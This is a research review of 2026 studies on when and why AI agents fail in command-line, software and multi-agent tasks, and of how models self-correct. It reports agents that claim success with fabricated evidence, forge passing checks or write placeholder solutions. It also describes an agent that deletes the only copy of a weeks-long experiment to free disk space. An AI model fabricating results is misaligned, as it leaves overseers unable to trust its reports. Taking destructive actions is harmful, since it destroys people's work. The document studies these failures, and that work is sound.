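Three studies from 2026 located the errors in failed agent runs, and their results differ on how early those errors occur. In command-line tasks, the median decisive error came at step 7, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. In multi-agent systems, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In software engineering, the median first mistake came at step 14, in runs with a median length of 23 steps.

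### Coding agents at the command line

Zhao, Li and colleagues studied failures on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks whose tests check only the final state of the computer. They combined three agent programs (OpenHands, MiniSWE and Terminus2) with seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 Coder, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and Devstral 2. After filtering, they had 1,794 runs on 89 tasks, and 1,184 of those runs had failed.

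Across the failed runs, annotators placed the decisive error at a median of step 7, the lock-in point at about step 12 and the first symptom at about step 16. They agreed very closely on these points, with a weighted kappa of at least 0.94. But both annotators started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have made their answers more similar.

The five steps between the first two medians suggest that a typical run stayed recoverable for five steps after the error. In fact, the median gap within a run was one step. The difference between two medians need not equal the median difference, as five invented runs show:

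| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | step 3 | step 3 | 0 |
| B | step 5 | step 11 | 6 |
| C | step 7 | step 13 | 6 |
| D | step 11 | step 12 | 1 |
| E | step 20 | step 20 | 0 |
| Median | step 7 | step 12 | 1 |

The median gap of one step between the error and lock-in isn't typical of the real runs either. Lock-in came at the same step as the error in 39% of them, one or two steps later in 17%, and three or more steps later in 44%. In 239 runs, about a fifth of the total, recovery remained possible for more than ten steps.

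The delay between the error and its first symptom needs the same caution. Zhao, Li and colleagues put it at around ten steps, but they compare the median step of the error with the median step of the first symptom, and the second median leaves out failed runs with no visible symptom.

The GPT-5 agent that built a website in the wrong place made its mistake at step 2, but the mistake stayed hidden until step 23. In one command, the agent had searched for the project's Git repository and tried to move into the folder that contained it. The command printed nothing, which is also what happens when a change of folder succeeds. If the search found no repository, the command would have left the agent in the same folder without reporting an error. The mistake showed only when the agent tried to add the finished pages and Git returned an error because the folder wasn't part of a repository. Printing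 the name of the current folder at any point in between would have exposed it.

Zhao, Li and colleagues left out runs that timed out or ended abnormally, which may make decisive errors look earlier than they are. A decisive error can come at step 80 only if the run lasts that long, and long runs are probably the most likely to time out.

### What caused the decisive errors

Zhao, Li and colleagues attribute 57.9% of decisive errors to misuse of available information, 32.8% to a lack of knowledge or ability, and 9.4% to the environment and other causes. The most common single cause was a false premise, where the agent acted on an assumption it hadn't checked. This accounts for 30.7% of all decisive errors and is included in the 57.9%. Neglecting a stated requirement accounts for another 14.9%.

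In one case, an agent running Gemini had to create a shared folder at /srv/shared. It tried to use sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, but got an error saying that sudo was not found. The agent then tried a two-part command that would create the folder without sudo and, only if that worked, use sudo to add a group of users. This produced another error about sudo, so the first part must have created the folder. But the agent concluded that it lacked permission to create it. It eventually built the folder with the correct access rules, but in its own home directory instead of at /srv/shared.

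Misusing information and lacking knowledge overlap. An agent that is wrong about how a tool behaves has a false premise, but it also lacks knowledge of the tool. Without false premises, misuse of information would account for only 27.2% of decisive errors, less than the share for missing knowledge and ability. The conclusion that agents fail more through misuse of information than through inability therefore depends on treating false premises as avoidable. That seems reasonable for command-line work, where one more command can often test an assumption, but it may not hold for tasks where assumptions are harder to check.

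The other two studies also trace many failures to bad decisions and beliefs. Wang and colleagues classify 42% of the faults in multi-agent runs as wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% as fabrications. In some fabrications, an agent passed a made-up placeholder, such as "YOUR\_GOOGLE\_MAPS\_API\_KEY", to a tool that then reported success.

Rahman and colleagues had language models sort the mistakes that annotators had marked. Errors of reasoning and planning made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. Counting every mistake would make faulty actions look like the main problem, although many of them follow from earlier errors of reasoning or planning.

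### Where faults enter multi-agent systems

Multi-agent systems divide a task among several agents, which makes it harder to tell which agent went wrong and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failed attempts at real-world questions, many of which require web research. In 126 of the attempts, an algorithm had assembled a team of GPT-4o agents for the question, and these runs had at most ten steps. The other 58, which had between 5 and 130 steps, came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which a coordinator directs agents that browse the web, read files, write code and use a terminal.

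Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The decisive mistake is the earliest one whose correction would turn the failure into a success. The experts judged this by reading, without rerunning the agents. Each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, and the three settled those by discussion.

The formal definition assumes that the agents take the right steps after the correction. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake decisive in every failed run, since correcting it would leave no mistakes. In practice, the experts looked for the most serious mistake, which can come later.

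Wang and colleagues reexamined these runs to find the origin of each failure, defined as the earliest fault whose consequences lasted to the end of the run. A separate instance of Claude read each run and filled in a 38-field record without using the human labels. The researchers report no figure for agreement between Claude and human annotators on these records. Of the 95 failed runs they analyzed, 88 came from Who&When, and in those the median origin was 18% of the way through the run. The median run had 9 steps for the algorithm-built teams and 33 for Magentic-One, so 18% is roughly the second step of a typical short run or the sixth step of a typical long one.

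The origin was the step that the experts marked as decisive in 40 of the 88 runs, an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11. When it was earlier, the median gap was three steps. In these cases, the agents' plan or list of known facts usually already contained a wrong assumption, and the experts chose the step where the agents acted on it, so both labels can be right.

The 11 later cases are real disagreements. Wang and colleagues say that in most of them, the agents had repaired the error the experts marked, and a different fault caused the failure.

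In 20% of the runs by algorithm-built teams, the manager gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the question before work started. This helps explain the low median. A single agent reading the original question wouldn't have this problem.

Wang and colleagues found a median distance from origin to symptom of 5.5 steps, or 67% of the run. This differs from the delay that Zhao, Li and colleagues measured, because Wang and colleagues place the symptom where the system delivers its failing answer or the run ends. An early origin is therefore almost always far from the symptom, even if an error message appeared right after the mistake.

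Wang and colleagues also found that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs ended for a reason unrelated to any agent's decision. The model provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinator and stopped the run. In 25 of these runs, the program running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of the 25 failures. Those agents may well have made mistakes, but the crash removed any chance to repair them, so it is doubtful that the mistakes decided the outcome.

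### Evidence that agents ignored

In 68 of the 95 failed runs (72%), Wang and colleagues found an observation or message that contradicted the error before the symptom appeared. In 32 of those 68, the evidence was already there when the fault entered. Agents ignored the evidence in 60 of the 68 runs (88%). In 41 of these, an agent received it and never mentioned it, and in the other 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 runs.

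The 88% comes only from failed runs, so it doesn't measure how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general. If an agent notices a contradiction and corrects its mistake, the run may succeed and so be excluded. Evidence is also easier to recognise in hindsight. An annotator who knows that a run failed can pick out one line of a web page as the crucial contradiction, while the agent had to find it among everything else on the page.

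In the command-line study, error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among runs with signals, agents responded to at least one before lock-in in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. This suggests that the outcome depended more on the agent's response than on whether a signal appeared. Some of the difference could still come from the tasks, since an agent is more likely to respond usefully to a signal when it understands the problem.

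### First mistakes in three kinds of work

Rahman and colleagues collected 2,518 runs in software engineering, terminal use and bioinformatics. The software engineering and terminal runs used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 Coder and Kimi K2, and the bioinformatics runs used eight models from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families. Human annotators marked the first mistake under the strict definition described earlier, which counts only decisions that change something.

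From this collection, the researchers selected 1,423 runs for a benchmark called TRAVERSE. The positions below come from the benchmark, and the last column comes from the full collection:

| Type of task | Runs with a first mistake | Median length of those runs | Median step of the first mistake | Failed runs with no marked mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 306 | 23 | 14 | 50% |
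| Terminal use | 541 | 24 | 7 | 43% |
| Bioinformatics | 38 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 28% |

The step numbers apparently start from zero, so step 7 would be the eighth step. The position of the first mistake also varied widely. In terminal tasks, the median was step 7 but the mean was 12.4, because some first mistakes came very late.

Mistakes come later in software engineering, probably because an agent fixing a bug usually begins by searching and reading the code, and reading a file can't count as a mistake under this definition. In many terminal tasks, by contrast, the agent has to install software or change settings almost immediately.

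In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they annotated thousands of coding runs. Environment problems and missing software clustered in the early stages, while edits in the wrong place and mistaken theories about a bug came later.

The terminal tasks have a median of 7 in both TRAVERSE and the command-line study, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two studies probably share many runs and their labels may share some judgements. Zhao, Li and colleagues took 71.4% of their runs from the *CodeTracer* collection. Rahman and colleagues also drew on it and checked their step labels against its annotations, which Li and colleagues had made by starting from the failing test and repeatedly asking which earlier decision had led to the problem.

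### Failures without a turning point

In 588 runs, about 43% of those that failed, Rahman and colleagues found no first mistake. They describe these as failures that build up gradually through several weak decisions. That is possible, but the labels show only that no individual step met the definition of a mistake. An agent can also fail because it never tests an important case, makes a reasonable guess that turns out to be wrong, or runs out of steps. The annotators may also have missed some mistakes.

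Zhao, Li and colleagues, by contrast, studied the same kind of terminal task but marked a decisive error in all 1,184 of their failed runs. The difference is too large for the choice of runs to explain, especially since the two studies share a source. Annotators can nearly always find a step to blame when they have to explain a failure, but they may find none if they look for a step that was wrong at the time.

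The answer also depends on who applies the definition. Shen and colleagues gave several readers the instructions that Rahman and colleagues wrote for model judges. Two GPT-6 models found a mistake in all but 1 of 47 failed coding runs, whereas OpenAI's o3 found none in 13 of them. A human annotator found none in 7 of 30.

Some failures may have no decisive step because the agent was never likely to succeed. Shen and colleagues ran their coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks, and it failed every time on 28 of them. Those tasks account for about 58% of all its failed runs. If an agent's chance of success is close to zero at the start, no later step can lower it by much. A reader can still find the first wrong step in such a run, but if it were corrected, the agent would probably go wrong somewhere else.

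Shen and colleagues excluded these tasks from their restart experiments, so the gradual decline they found in 30 of 47 failures occurred on tasks the agent was capable of completing. If an agent's chance of success falls from 60% to zero in six equal drops, no step is decisive in any useful sense, because each accounts for only a sixth of the loss.

A multi-agent run can also fail for more than one reason. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure in 34 of their 95 runs, though in 8 of these the second fault was in the surrounding program. If either of two faults would have ruined the answer alone, correcting only one wouldn't save the run, so neither is decisive under a strict reading of the Who&When rule.

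Researchers have proposed two ways around this. *DCFA* (2026), a method for tracing failures in multi-agent systems, defines the decisive error in such cases as the one whose correction would reduce the failure most. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) replaces the single answer with a set of plausible steps, because there may be several valid ways to do the task and the step at fault can differ between them. The second approach fits the evidence better when experts disagree for good reasons, but it doesn't produce the single step number that a study of timing needs.

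### How much of the difference comes from the method?

The three studies agree that a failure often starts well before it becomes visible, usually with a wrong belief or decision. They also agree that this error tends to come in the first third of the run in terminal tasks and question answering, but they don't support the same claim for software engineering.

The step at which the first mistake occurs can differ by a factor of two between types of task. In TRAVERSE, the software and terminal runs have almost the same median length, and annotators applied the same definition to both, but the median first mistake is at step 14 in one group and step 7 in the other.

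Research tasks show another pattern, with first errors in failed runs especially common in both the earliest and the latest parts. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found this in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, which annotated 2,790 runs by agents that used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web and write up an answer. The late errors make sense because searching was fairly low-risk, while choosing between candidates and writing the final answer were much riskier. An agent can search competently for most of a run and then commit to a claim that its sources don't support.

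Judges can also differ by a factor of two on where the first mistake falls in the same runs. Its median position in the 47 coding failures was 0.23 according to the two GPT-6 judges, 0.39 according to GPT-5.5 and 0.47 according to o3. All four judges had the same definition, so two studies could differ this much even if their agents behaved the same. A different definition can shift the result further, as the 37 Who&When runs with an earlier origin show.

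Run length explains part of the early timing in the command-line study. If every run took 27 steps with the same risk of a decisive error at each step, and 66% of runs failed, as in the study, the median decisive error would come at around step 10. The observed median, step 7, is only about three steps earlier than that, though it is seven steps before the midpoint of the run. A mix of easy and hard tasks could account for some of the remaining difference, since runs on hard tasks would tend to go wrong sooner.

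## Do models notice and repair their mistakes?

Many of the failed command-line runs stayed recoverable for several steps after the decisive error. To recover in that time, an agent must detect that something is wrong, locate the error and correct it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measures these three abilities separately. In the pen problem, a model might suspect that $250 is wrong but recheck only the subtraction, or it might find the wrong product but recalculate it as 170 again.

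### Asking a model to review its answer

By 2023, several studies had reported large gains from asking a model to criticise its own answer and try again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced the gains in two of these studies to the use of an answer key. The program checked each answer against the key and stopped as soon as the model was right, so a review could never change a right answer to a wrong one. With this check and at most two reviews, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Each question has five options, so replacing the reviews with random guesses among the untried options would have raised the score to 87.9%.

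Without the answer key, the scores fell:

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, grade-school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2, grade-school maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

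GPT-4 and Llama-2 answered only 200 questions per test, so a drop of two or three points could be due to chance. The wording of the request also mattered. With the mildest of three wordings, GPT-4-Turbo's final score was half a point below its first on both tests. No wording produced a gain.

A review can easily make a model's answers less accurate. Suppose a model gets a share a of its first answers right, and a review makes a fraction d of the right answers wrong and corrects a fraction f of the wrong ones. Accuracy after the review is a(1 − d) + (1 − a)f, which is higher than a only if (1 − a)f is greater than ad. For a model that is right 95% of the time, f has to be more than 19 times d. A strong model therefore has little to gain from a review unless it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models of 2023 could not do this.

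They also pointed out that reviews use computing time that could go to fresh attempts. Nine GPT-3.5 answers combined by majority vote scored 88.2% on the grade-school problems. Three copies of the model that criticised one another's answers, also producing nine responses in total, scored 83.0%.

### Finding an error and fixing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested separately whether models can find errors and whether they can correct them. Google's PaLM 2 wrote 2,186 step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically. People with no special expertise annotated four of the five kinds and agreed almost perfectly on the first wrong step. GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly identified the first wrong step, or reported correctly that there was no error, only 52.9% of the time.

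To test correction, the researchers had PaLM 2 rewrite the first wrong step, with up to eight tries to produce something different, and then continue from there. For comparison, they did the same from a randomly chosen step. The table gives the share of wrong answers that became right:

| Puzzle | Restart at the first error | Restart at a random step |
|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 24% | 12% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 44% | 20% |
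| Logical deduction | 37% | 22% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18% | 11% |
| Closing nested brackets | 18% | 5% |

Restarting at the right place produced between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many repairs, but on every puzzle more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong, so "can correct them" overstates the result. The program also made the task easier by rejecting any new step identical to the old one.

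Later work on small or older models found a similar pattern. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate errors in solutions to maths problems, even with access to a correct solution. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested four open models from 2024 or earlier, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. The models mostly failed to notice errors while reasoning. Inserting an expression of uncertainty as a percentage steered them away from wrong paths, but they solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when the error's location was known.

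In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models located their errors more precisely when they wrote their reasoning as separate thoughts instead of one continuous text. Restarting from the last correct thought then improved results by 15% to 31%. But these gains relied on a perfect checker to identify the wrong answers, the kind of help Huang and colleagues had objected to.

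Comparing repair rates between models can be misleading. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* found that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. Its explanation is that stronger models make "deeper" errors. A stronger model gets the easier problems right, so its errors are mostly on hard ones. A lower repair rate therefore doesn't mean that the stronger model would do worse at repairing the weaker models' errors.

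### What reinforcement learning changed

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to teach self-correction with examples. They collected wrong answers that Gemini 1.5 Flash had given to competition maths problems, paired them with right answers and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. The model got better at repairing mistakes from a fixed collection. But its own first answers changed during training, and it got worse at repairing those. DAgger addresses this mismatch between the mistakes a model is trained on and the ones it makes. Models trained on examples also tended to leave their first answer almost unchanged.

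Their own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on pairs of the model's own attempts. The first stage rewards good second attempts, while a penalty keeps the first attempts close to what they were. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of α × (r₂ − r₁) for the second, where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The bonus therefore adds α when the model corrects a wrong answer and subtracts α when it changes a right answer to a wrong one.

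The results on 500 maths problems were as follows, with the last two columns giving shares of all problems:

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these methods | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuning on pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Before SCoRe training, the model's second attempt lowered accuracy by 11.2 points. After training, it raised accuracy by 4.4 points, an improvement of 15.6. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. On a programming test with Gemini 1.0 Pro, by contrast, correcting more wrong answers accounted for 7.3 of the 9.2 points gained.

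With SCoRe, self-correction also raised accuracy more than independent sampling did for the same amount of computing. With a budget of 32 solutions per maths problem, sampling all 32 independently and voting raised accuracy by 7.4%, while sampling 16 and correcting each one once raised it by 10.5%.

A model trained with SCoRe still needs a prompt saying that its answer might contain an error. Reasoning models check their work without being asked, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how a model can learn to do this without examples of checking. The company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for a correct final answer and the required format. During training, its responses grew longer, it began to check its work and try other approaches, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At one point, its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased.

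DeepSeek illustrates this with a solution in which the model stops partway through an equation, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again. The algebra before those words is correct, so the extract shows a model rechecking its work, not repairing an error. The rise in accuracy doesn't show how much the rechecking contributed, because the model's first attempts may have improved too.

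Rechecking can be useful even without an obvious reason. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes reactive correction, which follows a visible contradiction or failed check, from proactive correction, in which a model questions an earlier step when nothing looks wrong. Proactive correction was largely absent in ordinary models but appeared consistently in reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families. Without it, a model can continue indefinitely from a false premise that never produces a contradiction. The study counted only corrections that led to a right answer, so it doesn't measure how often questioning earlier steps wasted time or did harm.

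### The self-correction blind spot

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it can't recognise it or because it doesn't check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own response, which the model then continued. For example, when the user's message said that 1 + 1 is 3, a model answered that it is 2. When the same sentence was in its own response, the model ended its turn without correcting it.

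Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

The blind spot is 0 if the model does equally well in both conditions and 1 if it never recovers from its own errors. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without extended reasoning and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning models had a small or even negative blind spot, with some exceptions, such as a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, whose blind spot was 49% on the simplest questions.

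Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five collections used to train ordinary chat models, the typical example contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections of reasoning text, the median example contained 30 and 170 such words, respectively. Fine-tuning the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples cut its blind spot by 76% on average. After fine-tuning, its accuracy on grade-school problems was 36.3% following its own errors and 55.6% following a user's. That gap amounts to a blind spot of 35%, down from 97%.

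Adding the single word "Wait" after the error worked even better, and brought ordinary models close to their reasoning versions:

| Ordinary model | Accuracy after its own error | With "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

These models had abilities they weren't using. But every response in the test contained an error, so a prompt to reconsider could only help. In ordinary use, "Wait" would also follow right answers, and the review experiments of 2023 showed how often a model can change those to wrong ones.

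The blind spot is also much less informative about the mistakes models make naturally. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, and they may have been unable to recognise the rest. Tsui therefore treats the 64.5% as a property of the experiment, not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in practice.

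The position of an error may matter, as well as who made it. A model can easily stop after a finished answer, but in the middle of a calculation it has to keep working. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors within chains of reasoning and found that open models often repaired them, including those not specially trained for long reasoning. In a similar test, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found such repairs in 27% of continuations.

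Models can recover from an error without visibly correcting it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in solutions to grade-school problems and had models from the DeepSeek-R1 family continue from them. The models reached the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases while leaving the error in their reasoning, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. The result held on newly written problems, so memorised answers can't explain it. Counting only visible corrections would therefore miss most of the R1 models' recoveries. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, recovered by openly backtracking in 43% of the grade-school cases and 82% of those from a harder set.

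### Recovery in agents

An agent can get information about its mistakes from its environment, but Rahman and colleagues found that agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of runs after a first mistake. In 38.5%, the agent's reasoning never acknowledged the mistake. Agents that did notice had usually seen an error message first, and they caught the mistake without a visible failure in only about one run in seven.

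The pooled recovery rate combines software engineering runs with computer-use runs, which in this study are runs in a terminal. Agents solved the task after a first mistake in 72% of the software runs but only 19% of the terminal runs. The pooled rate mostly reflects the terminal runs because the collection contains 1,851 of them and only 565 software runs. Weighting the two kinds equally would raise the rate to about 45%.

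Software agents recovered more often even though their reasoning missed the mistake in 76% of cases. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to feedback from the environment. An agent fixing a bug can usually run the project's tests. If an edit is wrong, a test may fail, or the program may crash and print a traceback, a list of the function calls that led to the crash. The agent can then fix the code without recognising which earlier decision was wrong, and a passing test confirms the repair. Terminal commands produce error messages too, but a command can run without error and still not serve the task, as happened repeatedly with the agent that built a website in the wrong folder.

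This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not check it by removing the tests. The two groups also differ in their tasks and in how easily an agent can undo a mistake. Rahman and colleagues describe the findings on recovery and noticing, and the contrasts between domains, as directional, because they rest on smaller samples than the main results.

Noticing a mistake made almost no difference to recovery for either software or terminal agents. Software agents recovered in 76% of runs whether or not they noticed, slightly above the 72% reported for software runs overall. Terminal agents recovered in 18% of runs when they noticed and 16% when they didn't.

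Pooling the software and terminal runs would make noticing look harmful. In a hypothetical set of 100 software runs and 300 terminal runs, agents recover in 80% of the software runs and 20% of the terminal runs, whether or not they notice the mistake. If they notice it in 25 of the software runs and 225 of the terminal runs, the pooled recovery rate is 26% when they notice and 50% when they don't. The difference arises only because most of the noticing happens in terminal runs, where recovery is rare. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

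Two language models judged whether agents noticed a mistake by checking if their later written reasoning acknowledged it, so a silent repair like those of the R1 models would count as not noticing. A mistake counts as recovered if the agent eventually solved the task, even if the mistake never affected the result.

An agent can also solve its task without undoing the damage it caused. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find. It completed the build and received full marks, but the folder had held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks.

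### Why wrong steps cluster

Wrong steps in these runs tended to follow other wrong steps:

| Type of task | Step is wrong after a correct step | Step is wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

Rahman and colleagues describe this as one wrong step making the next 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. The ratio does not establish that effect, because it also reflects differences between runs. Suppose that each step has a 1% chance of being wrong in 90 runs and a 50% chance in 10 others, where the task is too hard for the agent. Suppose also that all runs are equally long and no step affects any other. A step would still be wrong 3.6% of the time after a correct step and 42.5% after a wrong one, a ratio of about 12. This is because most wrong steps come from the 10 hard runs, so a step that follows a wrong one usually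 belongs to a hard run.

Difficulty can also vary within a run, as when an agent struggles with one installation and then moves on. And if an agent edits the wrong file in three consecutive steps, annotators may mark all three as wrong even though the agent made only one bad decision. Restarting the same run with and without the wrong step would distinguish between these explanations, as changing the history did in the running-sum experiment.

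The same percentages show that most streaks of wrong steps are short. If a wrong step is followed by another 40.4% of the time, the average streak lasts 1 / (1 − 0.404), or about 1.7 steps. For computer use, the average is about 2.4. Agents therefore often return to taking individually correct steps, even in terminal tasks, where they seldom complete the task after a mistake. In terminal runs with at least one mistake, agents made an average of 7.5 wrong steps, which implies about three streaks.

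As a result, the end of a failed run often looks normal. The last step was correct on its own terms in about 84% of failed software and terminal runs. This figure is high partly because annotators found no mistake in about 43% of failures, and the last step of those runs is correct by definition. Among failed runs with a marked mistake, the share would be about 72%.

### How coding agents respond to trouble

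Errors are also common in runs that succeed. Zhao, Li and colleagues found that agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful command-line runs. Rahman and colleagues, who studied the same kind of task, marked a mistake in 23% of successful runs because they counted only decisions that led the task away from a solution. Under Zhao and Li's broader definition, agents recovered in about 433 runs and failed in 1,184, so 27% of the runs with an error ended in success.

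Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts took 12. Zhao, Li and colleagues therefore suggest that agents limit the time they spend on a repair. But an attempt ends once the repair works and can otherwise continue until the agent gives up, so failed attempts would tend to be longer even if persistence sometimes worked.

Agents responded to error signals in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones, but this comparison has a similar weakness. A response counted only if it came before lock-in. Successful runs have no lock-in, so their agents had the whole run to respond. In failed runs, the median first symptom came later than the median lock-in, so many of those agents probably saw their first error signal too late for a response to count. Some of the gap may still reflect how well agents used the evidence, but the comparison can't show how much.

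After lock-in, most agents kept working. The annotators classified each failed run by what the agent mainly did next:

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
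| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
| Stops soon afterwards | 18% | 4% | 2 |

Some agents noticed that something was wrong but misjudged the cause and repaired the wrong problem. This group used more steps than any other, which fits the finding that noticing a mistake did little to help agents recover in terminal tasks.

Fabrication was more common than the table suggests, because it often accompanied other behaviour. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed a result or a completed task on the basis of false evidence. The fabrication began at or after lock-in in 84% of these runs, and its median starting point was the lock-in step. Zhao, Li and colleagues conclude that agents fabricate in response to a failure they can't repair, and that fabrication doesn't cause the failure.

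The timing also leaves open the possibility that fabrication itself caused the lock-in. An agent that fakes a result usually stops looking for a real one, and in some runs it might still have solved the task if it had not done so. Rahman and colleagues also found agents that wrote placeholder solutions or forged a passing check, most often in open-ended tasks with no automatic test to expose them.

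## Does the risk of failure rise or fall as a task goes on?

Agents repair some of their mistakes and build on others, so their risk of failing could rise or fall as a task goes on. If it falls, an agent that has worked correctly for an hour is less likely to fail in the next minute than one that has just started. Most of the debate relies on data from METR, which tests agents on tasks of very different lengths.

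### METR's time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how long a person needs to complete it, however long the agent takes. Its researchers run an agent on many tasks, mostly in software, and fit a curve to the results:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ).

Here S(t) is the success rate on tasks that take a person t minutes, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which its success rate is 50%. In March 2025, on METR's first set of 170 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

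Horizons have grown quickly since then. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, November 2026) estimates GPT-5.2's 50% horizon at about 17 hours on a later, larger set of METR tasks. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the abilities that matter for AI research as improving quickly but becoming harder to measure.

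The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. When METR (2026) released an enlarged set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in human times included. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

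### A half-life for agents

METR's curve compares different tasks and uses only the final result of each run. Reading it as a survival curve requires treating success on a two-hour task as surviving two hours of work, and success on a one-hour task as surviving the first of those hours. The hazard is then the risk of failing per minute of human working time. This differs from the risk of a first error, because an agent that makes a mistake and fixes it has survived.

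The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, read the data this way and proposed the simplest possible model, a constant hazard. Success then halves each time the task gets longer by h:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h).

This is the formula pⁿ again, with n counting minutes of human time instead of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, which would explain why an agent that can do one day's work may not manage two. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

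The model also predicts the horizon at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, close to the 15 minutes METR estimated. The 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, or 51 seconds. Ord judged that this curve fit about as well as METR's, with one fewer parameter. He took that as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

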